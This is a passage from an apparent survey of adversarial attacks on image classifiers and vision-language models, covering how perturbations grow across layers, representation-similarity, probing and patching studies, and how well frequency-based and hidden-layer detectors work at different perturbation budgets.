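Neurons in the same layer changed by different amounts, and the most sensitive tenth changed clearly more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues ran targeted attacks towards ten different classes and listed the most sensitive neurons for each. The lists were very similar across targets in early layers but differed greatly in late layers. A detector could therefore monitor mostly the same early-layer neurons for every target class, if the changes there are large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation.

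In the last hidden layer, the more sensitive neurons also tended to contribute more to the wrong prediction, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive tenth by 0.95, the network resisted attacks better than when they weakened the same number of other neurons. But at a multiplier of about 0.7, weakening the sensitive neurons made accuracy on clean images collapse, while the network with other neurons weakened still worked.

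### Random noise compared with an attack

If random noise grew inside a network as much as an attack does, we could learn little about attacks from the growth. Zhang and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer measurement with Gaussian noise. In the standard network, the ratio peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose again through the remaining layers. They suggest that early layers, which respond to edges and textures, are especially sensitive to fine-grained noise. They used five preset noise strengths and did not match them to the size of the attacks, so the curves can be compared by shape but not by height.

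In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) scaled random noise to the same magnitude as FGSM perturbations that changed the predicted class of CIFAR-10 images. Their networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, each have three stages made up of residual units (blocks with a skip connection). ResNet-110 has 18 units per stage.

Both kinds of perturbation mostly grew through the first two stages, and the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end. Rothauge and colleagues plotted the results for ten images, which they describe as representative of many more.

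The late jump is surprising because the last units can amplify fewer directions than earlier ones. To explain it, Rothauge and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each unit and its singular values σₖ, the factors by which the unit stretches a perturbation in different directions. If αₖ is the part of the incoming perturbation that lies in direction k, the outgoing perturbation has length

√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

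How much a unit changes the length of a perturbation depends on how closely the perturbation aligns with the direction the unit stretches most. For example, if a unit stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and halves another, a perturbation of length 1 comes out with length 0.64 when its component in the stretched direction is 0.1, and 3.2 when that component is 0.8. In the last unit of ResNet-110, the adversarial perturbation was much more closely aligned with the most-stretched direction than in earlier units, while random perturbations showed no such alignment. The length calculated this way was also a good estimate of the actual change.

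These measurements support the theoretical argument that an attack's direction matters more than its size. Rothauge and colleagues tested only FGSM and left open whether the effects of other attacks also jump at the end of the network. Some probably do not, since the effects of attacks that Huang and colleagues aimed at an internal layer peaked at different depths depending on the target.

### A few large steps

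Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose that an attack's effect grows mostly at a small number of steps between layers. Let dₖ be the squared ℓ2 distance between the clean and attacked activations at layer k, divided by the number of activations in that layer. The *amplification* at the next step is

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001)

where the small constant prevents division by zero. If the average squared change is 0.01 in one layer and 0.05 in the next, the amplification is just under 5.

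As a baseline, they compared clean images with randomly cropped, flipped and noisy copies. For each step, they set a limit at the mean amplification for these harmless pairs plus three standard deviations. They then tested FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and an attack based on the Carlini–Wagner loss, all with a budget of 8/255, on four networks and three datasets.

On average, at least one step exceeded its limit in 87.5% of attacked pairs and 3.6% of harmless pairs. The rate was 99.9% for PGD, 93.9% for FGSM, 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. When Yun and colleagues added up the amplifications of all the steps for an attacked image, the largest one accounted for 70% of the total on average. Its location varied:

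| Dataset and networks | Attacked pairs above a limit | Share of the largest step | Where the largest step usually was |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and 34 | 97.5%, 89.8% | 90%, 76% | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 and 13 | 95.8%, 96.8% | 67%, 63% | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 and 34 | 83.5%, 84.1% | 60%, 51% | Stage 3 to stage 4 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 and 13 | 82.3%, 83.9% | 80%, 78% | Stage 4 to stage 5 |
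| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and 34 | 84.6%, 86.2% | 76%, 71% | Stage 3 to stage 4 |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 and 13 | 84.1%, 81.6% | 53%, 78% | Pixels to stage 1 |

The location of the largest step depends partly on layer size, because the measure divides the distance between the clean and attacked versions by the number of activations in the layer. ResNet-18 has 512 activations in its last hidden layer but only 10 logits on CIFAR-10. If the distance were the same in both layers, dividing by 10 instead of 512 would produce an amplification of about 51. With the 100 logits of CIFAR-100 this factor is about 5, and with the 1,000 logits of ImageNet it is about one half. The largest step was at the logits only on CIFAR-10, where the factor is greatest. The comparison with harmless pairs avoids this problem, because the same factor applies to both kinds of pair.

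That comparison has a different weakness because many of the harmless pairs start further apart than the attacked ones. Cropping or flipping a photograph usually changes its pixels by much more than 8/255. The distance between the harmless images may therefore grow less simply because it starts larger. Random noise of the same size as the attack, which Rothauge and colleagues used, would be a stricter test.

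Yun and colleagues made these paired measurements at only one budget, and their formula would need adjusting for smaller ones. If every pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale changes by one grey level, d₀ is 0.000015, much less than the constant in the denominator. The formula would then give about an eighth of the true amplification at the first step. For a change of eight grey levels, it would underestimate that amplification by less than a tenth.

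### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

Zhang and colleagues describe features that drift gradually from their clean values, whereas Yun and colleagues describe a few large shifts. The same network could fit both descriptions, although they seem contradictory.

One reason is that successive amplifications multiply, while the 70% figure comes from adding them. Suppose a network has eight steps, seven with an amplification of 2 and one with an amplification of 32. The largest amplification is 70% of the sum (32 of 46). But the overall growth is 2⁷ × 32 = 4,096, or twelve doublings, of which the large step contributes five and the small steps contribute seven. A network with a 70% concentration could therefore still get most of its growth from the ordinary steps.

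The studies also divide the networks differently. Yun and colleagues compare whole stages, and the last stage of a ResNet-34 contains six convolutional layers. A 32-fold amplification across that stage could come from each layer amplifying by a factor of about 1.8, which would look gradual in a layer-by-layer plot.

Averaging can also hide jumps. If each image had a single jump but at a different depth, the average over all images would rise smoothly. Zhang and colleagues report averages over images and neurons, while Yun and colleagues find the largest step for each image.

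How an attack's effect grows through the layers depends on the attack, even when the network and the measure stay the same. On one ResNet-18, Steinberg and Munro found smooth growth with the basic iterative method and late jumps with the other two attacks. There is good evidence that the effect usually grows with depth, and that it often grows unusually fast at some point in the network. There is much less evidence that this point is always in the same place, and Yun and colleagues describe their hypothesis as dependent on the setting.

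### Similarity across a set of images

Distances describe how far each image has moved. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, instead measures whether a set of images keeps the same arrangement. Put the clean activations of n images in a matrix X with one row per image, put the attacked activations in a matrix Y, and subtract the mean of every column. The linear version is then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

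where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale, and a CKA of 0 means that they are unrelated.

For example, suppose four images have clean activations of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If an attack rotates all four activations by 90°, each moves a distance of 1.41 but CKA remains 1. If the attack instead swaps the activations of the first and third images, only those two move, also by 1.41 each, and CKA falls to 0.5.

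Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to measure the similarity between a network's representations of clean and attacked images at every layer. They attacked the networks using PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on two small subsets of ImageNet. In the standard networks, similarity stayed high in the early layers (up to a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) and then fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high throughout. They report that similarity in the early layers also stayed high at other budgets and in other architectures.

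*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) classified each test image by its nearest neighbour among the training images, using one layer's activations at a time. In the first layer, this method was about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. In deeper layers, its accuracy approached the network's own.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, extended the comparison to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image. In standard networks, clean and attacked activations again differed most near the end, whichever training method was used. Increasing the budget used in adversarial training made the clean and attacked activations more alike, especially in late layers. Because this result comes from changing the training budget, it doesn't show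 how a fixed network responds as an attacker's ε increases. The sensitivity ratios at eight budgets are more informative about that.

One of their networks did not fit the pattern. It had adversarial training only in the contrastive phase, and its similarity dropped in the middle layers. Adversarially training the whole network with class labels reduced the drop and made the network more resistant to attack.

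A detector could still find signs of an attack in early layers where similarity is high. *POUR* (2025) proves that CKA is unaffected by rotation or uniform scaling and changes little when some channels stretch slightly more than others, so it can miss changes that a distance measure would detect. CKA also misses any shift that is the same for every image, because it subtracts each activation's mean across images. Suppose an attack adds 0.3 to one activation on every image, and that activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean images. CKA would stay at exactly 1, but a detector that read only this activation could reach an AUROC of 0.98 if the clean values are normally distributed.

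*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) cites several earlier papers on the weaknesses of linear CKA, but reports that other measures agreed with it when comparing adversarially trained networks with one another. Cianfarani and colleagues also got similar results with other measures. The decline in late layers is therefore probably real, but checking the early layers requires a test for small, consistent changes.

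### The missing clean image

All of these comparisons require the clean version of the attacked image, which a detector doesn't have. An attack with a normalised distance of 0.3 has moved the image by less than a third of the distance to a typical other image, so its activations may look like those of an ordinary photograph. The 87.5% that Yun and colleagues report is therefore not a detection rate. Their detector instead checks whether a single image's layers are consistent with one another.

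CKA does not need the clean original of each attacked image if it compares layers with each other. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) computes the similarity between every pair of layers in vision transformers, once for clean test images and once for a batch of attacked images, and subtracts the clean values from the attacked ones. The clean images serve only as a general reference, but the method needs a batch of images under the same attack, and a detector often has to classify a single image.

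## Studies of which concepts and features an attack changes

The distance between clean and attacked activations measures the size of a shift but doesn't show which features changed. A shift of a given length could replace the evidence for "lemon" with evidence for "tomato", or it could match no property of any real image. The first kind would probably be harder to detect in the late layers, because the lemon image would have the internal features of a tomato image.

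### Probes for colour and shape

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one concept from a layer's activations h. It computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe on images that people have labelled adjusts only its weights w and bias b, and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe works on new images, the layer holds information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

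One small experiment applied probes to the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers took about 2,900 photographs of fruit and vegetables in 36 classes, labelled them with concepts such as colours and shapes, and trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer. They then ran an iterative sign attack with ε = 3, but did not state the pixel scale. This would be a small budget if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but would allow any change if they ran from 0 to 1.

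As the attack changed the model's prediction from lemon to tomato, the output of the "ovaloid" probe at layer 11 fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose. The "sphere" probe's output did not change at layers 0 and 6. In an attack from lemon to banana, the "yellow" probe's output stayed the same at layers 0, 6 and 11, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

The researchers proposed detecting attacks by looking for disagreement between probes at early and late layers. A concept's probability might be near 0 at layer 0 and near 1 at layer 11, or it might rise and then fall back to near 0. In one attacked image, a concept's probability was 0.35 at layer 4, 0.8 at layer 8 and 0 at layer 10. Unlike the paired distances in the previous section, this test doesn't need the clean original image.

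The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledged. They showed only a few examples, gave no false alarm rate, and were not confident that their probes measured the intended concepts. Someone also has to choose and label the concepts in advance. Because the "sphere" probe worked better in later layers, its output at layer 0 may stay the same whatever the attack does there, and a clean photograph of a round fruit may show the same rise between early and late layers. Colour probes worked at every layer, so tracking "yellow" and "red" through the lemon-to-tomato attack would be a fairer test.

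False information may tend to become readable to probes late in CLIP, whatever the kind of attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained probes on photographs with the name of a wrong class written across them, a visible change with no norm limit. Probe accuracy for the pictured object improved gradually across layers, but accuracy for the written word rose sharply around the second half of the network.

### Counting active features

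A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few for each image. Researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance, and they can count how many features are active.

The collection can contain more features than the network has activations because feature directions can overlap, which is called *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attacks exploit this interference. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 others. Raising all 200 by 0.1 raises the reading for the target by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the image corresponds to the target feature. Many tiny pixel changes can add up in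 a single neuron in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed more features together and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for real images they had only indirect evidence. Their autoencoders reconstructed the activations of a ResNet18 more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

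They also counted active features in clean and attacked images, with 100,000 images per condition. The AUROC columns below are estimates from their averages and standard errors, assuming that the counts are normally distributed.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Estimated AUROC, FGSM | Estimated AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.3×) | 40.4 (1.1×) | 0.84 | 0.66 |
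| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.3×) | 42.1 (1.3×) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.1×) | 75.9 (1.2×) | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.03×) | 101.5 (1.4×) | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.02×) | 351.4 (2.8×) | 0.53 | above 0.99 |

PGD raised the feature count by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 in the earlier layers and 2.8 in layer 4. FGSM had its largest effect in the layers nearest the input image and almost none in layer 4. If the estimates are roughly right, the best layer for a detector that counts features depends on the attack, because layer 4 would separate PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but would be nearly useless against FGSM.

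Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that builds up with depth. But the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images, and PGD often produces very confident errors, so unusually large activations could switch on many features even if interference plays no special role. The paper doesn't give the ε of these attacks. It also lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of a ResNet50 (the last stage of a ResNet18 has 512 channels). In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences in their chart of the counts.

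Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether an autoencoder trained on clean images can also describe attacked ones. They used a CLIP encoder and ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.02, and kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The network then classified 1% to 2% of the attacked images correctly when the replaced layer was 2, 5 or 8, and 11% when it was layer 11. The features therefore preserved most of what made the attacks work. At layer 11, however, the reconstruction also reduced accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%, so feature counts are less trustworthy there.

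### Real features or meaningless flaws

Researchers disagree about whether the features that an attack changes are useful for classifying images. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many are. On their account, ordinary images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the correct class but that people don't notice and a tiny perturbation can reverse. An attack that makes a network mistake a cat for a dog would add a dog's non-robust features to the cat image.

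Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment:

1. Attack every training image so that a network assigns it a chosen wrong class.
2. Relabel the image with that class, so that a cat attacked towards "dog" is now labelled "dog".
3. Train a new network on these images and labels.
4. Test the new network on clean images with their correct labels.

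Every training label looks wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified clean images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps identify real dogs.

Nakkiran replied with attacks designed to fool one network but not others trained the same way. A network trained on relabelled images from these attacks did not learn to classify clean images. Such attacks seem to exploit flaws in one network's weights, and Crawford and colleagues call them *adversarial bugs*.

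The two kinds of adversarial image also react differently to small edits. Crawford and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ 16/255 and then applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. After these edits, the network still assigned the attacker's chosen class to 95% of ordinary PGD images. It did so for only 4% of the images built not to fool other networks, and it assigned 86% of them their original class again. A detector that compares predictions before and after a slight crop might therefore catch bugs but miss attacks that use real features.

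Others dispute the word "real". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like patterns are useful, and proposes judging usefulness across several training methods. Gorton and Lewis take a middle position. They propose that attacks activate combinations of circuits that are useful individually but interfere with each other. This would explain why a network can learn from relabelled attacks even if no single pattern in them represents "dog".

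These views lead to different predictions for concept probes in a late layer. If an attack adds the target's features, the outputs of probes for the target's concepts should rise, those for the original's concepts should fall, and those for shared concepts should stay the same. If it exploits a flaw, the predicted class could change while the probe outputs stay the same or change haphazardly. The lemon-to-tomato result fits the first prediction.

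That is weak support, however, because the probe and the classifier read the same activations. Tomatoes are usually round, so the "sphere" probe's direction probably overlaps with the direction that raises the "tomato" score. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, a shift of 5 in the tomato direction moves the probe's reading by 3, even if the attack has exploited a flaw. Running the same probes on attacks that don't transfer to other networks, which the CLIP researchers listed as future work, would be more informative.

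### Which layers cause the wrong answer

A probe can read information that the network never uses, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) warns in a study of vision transformers that count objects. *Activation patching* directly tests whether the network uses an activation. The researcher runs the network on the clean image and saves its activations, then runs it on the attacked image with one activation replaced by its clean value. If the network then gives the correct answer, restoring that activation was enough to undo the attack.

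Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project, applied this to GoogLeNet with 256 ImageNet images. They treated each convolutional filter as one neuron and patched every neuron in turn. Let L be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the attacker's class. Their measure is

patch effect = (L_patched − L_attacked) / (L_clean − L_attacked)

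which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. If L is 10 for the clean image, −10 for the attacked one and −6 after patching, the effect is 0.2.

For each image, one neuron stood out, with an effect about 0.2 above the average. This leading neuron was in layer 32 or later for 254 of the 256 images, and in the last 15 layers for 161. The images had 184 different leading neurons, so there was no universal "attack neuron". Even when all the attacks had the same target class, there were 87 different leading neurons. Searching for small groups of connected neurons raised the average effect to 0.26. Most groups had only two or three neurons, nearly all of them in the final 20 layers.

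Rathi and Yu conclude that PGD exploits neurons in later layers. Their result is also consistent with an attack that affects early layers just as much but spreads its effect over more neurons there. For example, if the effect is split equally among 100 early neurons and later passes through five, repairing one early neuron recovers about 1% of the difference, while repairing one of the five recovers 20%. In a simple chain of layers, replacing all the activations in any one layer, even an early one, would fully restore the clean answer. The result therefore indicates where the effect is concentrated, but doesn't rule out a detectable trace in early layers.

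An effect of 0.2 is also modest, since the wrong class in the example above would still lead by 6. Patching clean values into an attacked run shows only which activations are sufficient to repair the answer. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that testing whether they are necessary requires patching corrupted values into a clean run.

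In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to that reverse direction. They took the shift that a targeted attack causes in a late layer, broke it into three main directions, and added one direction at a time to the clean activations. In five ImageNet networks, one or two of the three were typically enough to raise the target class and lower the original one, although more slowly than the full shift. The third often supported the original class.

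Many of these directions were similar across attack algorithms and starting classes when the target was the same. For example, images of a fire truck and an orange attacked towards "taxi" moved partly in the same direction. This can be true even though Rathi and Yu found 87 different neurons for a single target, because a direction combines many neurons, and the one with the largest individual effect can vary from image to image. A detector might work better if it monitored directions rather than single neurons, though it would need directions for every class an attacker could choose.

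Mikriukov and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns, or concepts, in the late-layer activations of clean and attacked images. In images of fire trucks perturbed to be classified as "taxi", the windscreen concept moved to other parts of the image, and the basic iterative method produced a new concept that they could not interpret. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which made the smallest perturbations, changed the fewest concepts in all five networks.

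### Models that describe images in words

In a vision-language model, an image encoder feeds a language decoder, and either could determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed 200 photographs within an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." They tracked the attack across layers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer and ranks all 152,064 vocabulary entries as if that layer were the last. A negative shift below means "coconut" ranked higher than it did for the clean image.

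| Outcome | Images | Shift where the encoder's output enters the decoder | Shift at the decoder's last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack moved the encoder and the output mentioned the target | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Attack moved the encoder but the output did not mention the target | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Encoder resisted the attack | 153 (50 measured) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

The encoder's output moved towards "coconut" in every group. For resistant images, the decoder reversed the shift around layers 15 to 18 of 28. A detector that uses only the encoder's output might therefore flag attacks that don't change the model's description.

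Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the decoder determines the outcome and that the encoder does not separate susceptible images from resistant ones. The evidence is mixed. The encoder shift was 58% larger for susceptible images, and they defined these groups partly by how well the attack had worked on the encoder. They also describe the decoder as amplifying successful attacks, but the shift in rank was smaller at the end than at the start. In another test, "coconut" ranked 3,488th after the word "A" for all 200 images, clean and attacked. They interpret this as a fixed property of the model, but it could also mean that the calculation left out the image.

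They could not use patching to test whether the layers where the reversal occurs cause it. *Where To Look?* (2026) does patch the image encoder of a vision-language model, but it uses random noise instead of an attack.

### Results at more than one budget

The CLIP probing experiment, the feature counts, both intervention studies and the Qwen study did not vary the attacker's ε. Two other analyses varied it but did not follow concepts from layer to layer.

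Crawford and colleagues measured how the mix of real features and bugs changes with the budget. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and calculated how much the copies' average output differed between the clean and attacked images. They divided this difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies also respond as if the class had changed, while a value near 0 indicates a bug.

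At small ℓ∞ budgets, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on standard networks were bugs. Above a certain budget, most of them used features that the copies shared. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs at small budgets, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 to manipulate the shared features.

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether overlap between classes in the last layer predicts an attack's side effects. Turning a truck into a car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They forced more overlap by passing all ten CIFAR-10 classes through a narrow layer, then correlated the predicted side effects with the actual ones:

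| Width of the narrow layer | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Quadrupling the budget changed the correlation much less than widening the layer did. Larger budgets made the side effects less predictable in the three narrower networks and more predictable in the widest.

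The results from Crawford and colleagues matter more for detection. If small attacks are more often bugs, lowering ε may change the kind of trace an attack leaves as well as its size. A detector based on concept probes could then work at 8/255 and fail at 1/255 because the smaller attack doesn't change the concepts the detector checks.

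## How detection rates change with the perturbation budget

In several experiments, researchers changed only the perturbation budget and kept the classifier, the attack and the kind of detector the same.

### A detector attached to a hidden layer

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues used a small convolutional network as a detector. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 to 91.3% accuracy and froze its weights. They then attacked 45,000 training images and trained the detector to tell clean images from attacked ones. The detector takes the activations of one ResNet layer and outputs the probability that the image is attacked.

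They ran FGSM and the basic iterative method with ℓ∞ budgets of 1 to 4 grey levels, and an ℓ2 version of the iterative method with budgets of 20 to 80 on the 0 to 255 scale. Those ℓ2 budgets are 0.08 to 0.31 on the 0 to 1 scale, below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. They also ran DeepFool, which has no budget. They then measured the detector's accuracy on every clean test image and its attacked version, whether or not the attack had worked, so guessing would score 50%.

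Attacks with larger budgets generally fooled the classifier more often and were easier to detect. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against every attack that reduced it below 10%. An attacker who ignored this detector therefore could not do serious damage without usually being detected. Among attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy equally, FGSM was the easiest to detect and DeepFool the hardest, and ℓ2 attacks were slightly harder to detect than ℓ∞ ones.

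Metzen and colleagues also tested the detector at different depths in the classifier. For each attack with a budget, they used the smallest ε that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Against FGSM and the iterative methods, the detector worked best at a middle layer, where the network has extracted some abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution. Against DeepFool, it worked best at a later layer.

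#### Training at one budget and testing at another

A detector trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones from the same attack, but one trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. A simple model shows one way this can happen. Suppose the detector gives each image a single score, clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each additional grey level in the perturbation budget raises the mean score by 1.

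- Training at four grey levels puts the threshold halfway between the two means, at 2. Against attacks of one grey level, this detector catches only 16% and has an accuracy of 57%.
- Training at one grey level puts the threshold at 0.5. Against attacks of four grey levels, this detector catches nearly all of them, but it also flags 31% of clean images, for an accuracy of 85%.

Both detectors use the same score and differ only in their thresholds, so they have the same AUROC at every budget. Because Metzen and colleagues reported accuracy, we can't tell whether their large-budget detectors had learned the wrong features or only had thresholds that were too high.

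Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger images, using a VGG-16 network and ten ImageNet classes. They tested ℓ∞ budgets of 2 to 6 grey levels and ℓ2 budgets of 400, 800 and 1,200 on the 0 to 255 scale. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, these ℓ2 budgets change each value by about 1, 2 and 3 grey levels. Detectors reached at least 85% accuracy in every setting except the iterative ℓ2 attack at 400, where the detector stayed at chance. Yet a detector trained on the same attack at 1,200 was 78% accurate on images attacked at 400, so the smaller perturbations had left a detectable trace that the detector trained on them had missed. Metzen and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of the optimisation. A failed detector is therefore weak evidence that an attack leaves no trace, particularly at small budgets.

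Detectors trained on one attack did not always work on others. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the iterative method also worked on FGSM, but those trained on FGSM did poorly on the iterative method. Detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks on CIFAR-10 but well on ImageNet, where the one trained on the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool was between 81% and 91% accurate on all five attacks.

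### Detectors that use frequencies

A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped patterns with different widths and directions. For each pattern, it gives a *magnitude*, the strength of the stripes, and a *phase*, their position. If an attack adds ε, −ε, ε and −ε to a row of four pixels, the transform of this perturbation has a magnitude of 4ε for the finest pattern and zero for every other. Shifting the perturbation by one pixel changes the phase but leaves the magnitude at 4ε. Many tiny changes that look random in the pixels can therefore add up to a few large values in the transform.

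Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built detectors on this idea. They attacked a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. For attacks that have an ℓ∞ budget, they set it to 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, just under 8/255. They kept the successful attacks and trained a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, on the Fourier transforms. One version used only the magnitudes from the image's transform. The others used the magnitudes or phases from the transforms of the network's *feature maps*, the two-dimensional grids of activations that convolutional layers output.

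| What the detector uses | FGSM | Basic iterative | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, magnitudes | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Feature maps, magnitudes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Feature maps, phases | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On CIFAR-10, a detector can catch the three attacks that use the full perturbation budget from the image alone, without the network's internal layers. The evidence is mostly in the middle frequencies. Against the basic iterative method, either of the two middle quarters of the frequencies alone gave an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.54 for the coarsest quarter and 0.59 for the finest. Against the two minimum-size attacks, the image alone was nearly useless, but the feature maps made detection possible.

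### AutoAttack at five budgets

Lorenz and colleagues ran the magnitude detector against AutoAttack at five ℓ∞ budgets in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They trained a standard WideResNet 28-10, a common architecture in RobustBench, on each of several datasets. The results below are for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-32, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes but only 32×32 pixels per image. The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

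| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10: attack success | F1, image only | F1, feature maps | ImageNet-32: attack success | F1, image only | F1, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 96.3 | 96.8 | 100% | 79.8 | 99.7 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 92.3 | 88.8 | 99.9% | 65.3 | 97.7 |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 82.4 | 79.0 | 100% | 55.5 | 94.3 |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 69.6 | 62.8 | 99.7% | 50.3 | 89.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 55.5 | 50.0 | 92.8% | 51.6 | 76.6 |

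(In the paper, the image-only figures for CIFAR-10 at 0.5/255 are in the wrong columns. The F1 above follows from the only order that agrees with the paper's own formulas.)

The test sets are balanced, so random guessing gives an F1 of about 50 and flagging every image gives 67. The miss rates mostly change in steps of a third of a percentage point, which implies 300 attacked test images per setting. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

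The values in every column fall as the budget shrinks, apart from small fluctuations near chance. On CIFAR-10, detection and attack success fall together. At 0.5/255 the detector performs at chance, but the attack fails on three out of four images. On ImageNet-32, by contrast, the attack still succeeds almost every time at 1/255. At that budget, the image-only detector is at chance and the feature-map detector reaches 89.

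How much the internal layers help also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-32 they are far more informative than the pixels at every budget. On CIFAR-10 the random forest did no better with feature maps than with the image alone. Logistic regression did better with feature maps, but the better classifier's result with feature maps is within about three points of the better classifier's result with the image at every budget. Both datasets have 32×32 images, so resolution can't explain the difference. ImageNet-32 has 100 times as many classes, and its images may vary more, which would hide a faint perturbation in the pixels.

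*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) reported weaker results for feature maps in an earlier test on ImageNet, which used a pretrained network and ordinary images instead of the 32-pixel versions. The best F1 with feature maps was 96.7 at 8/255, but it fell to 67.9 at 1/255 and 59.0 at 0.5/255. The attack succeeded on at least 96.9% of images at every budget. The 89 on ImageNet-32 is therefore not a general figure for ImageNet at 1/255.

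They also tested AutoAttack's four parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With feature maps, logistic regression reached an F1 of 96 against APGD with the cross-entropy loss, 93 against its targeted version, 75 against the Square attack and 55 against FAB, the minimum-size attack. In its standard mode, AutoAttack runs the four in order, trying each one only on images where the earlier attacks failed. On a standard network at 8/255, APGD succeeds on nearly every image, so the AutoAttack results at that budget probably come almost entirely from APGD.

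### Success under detection

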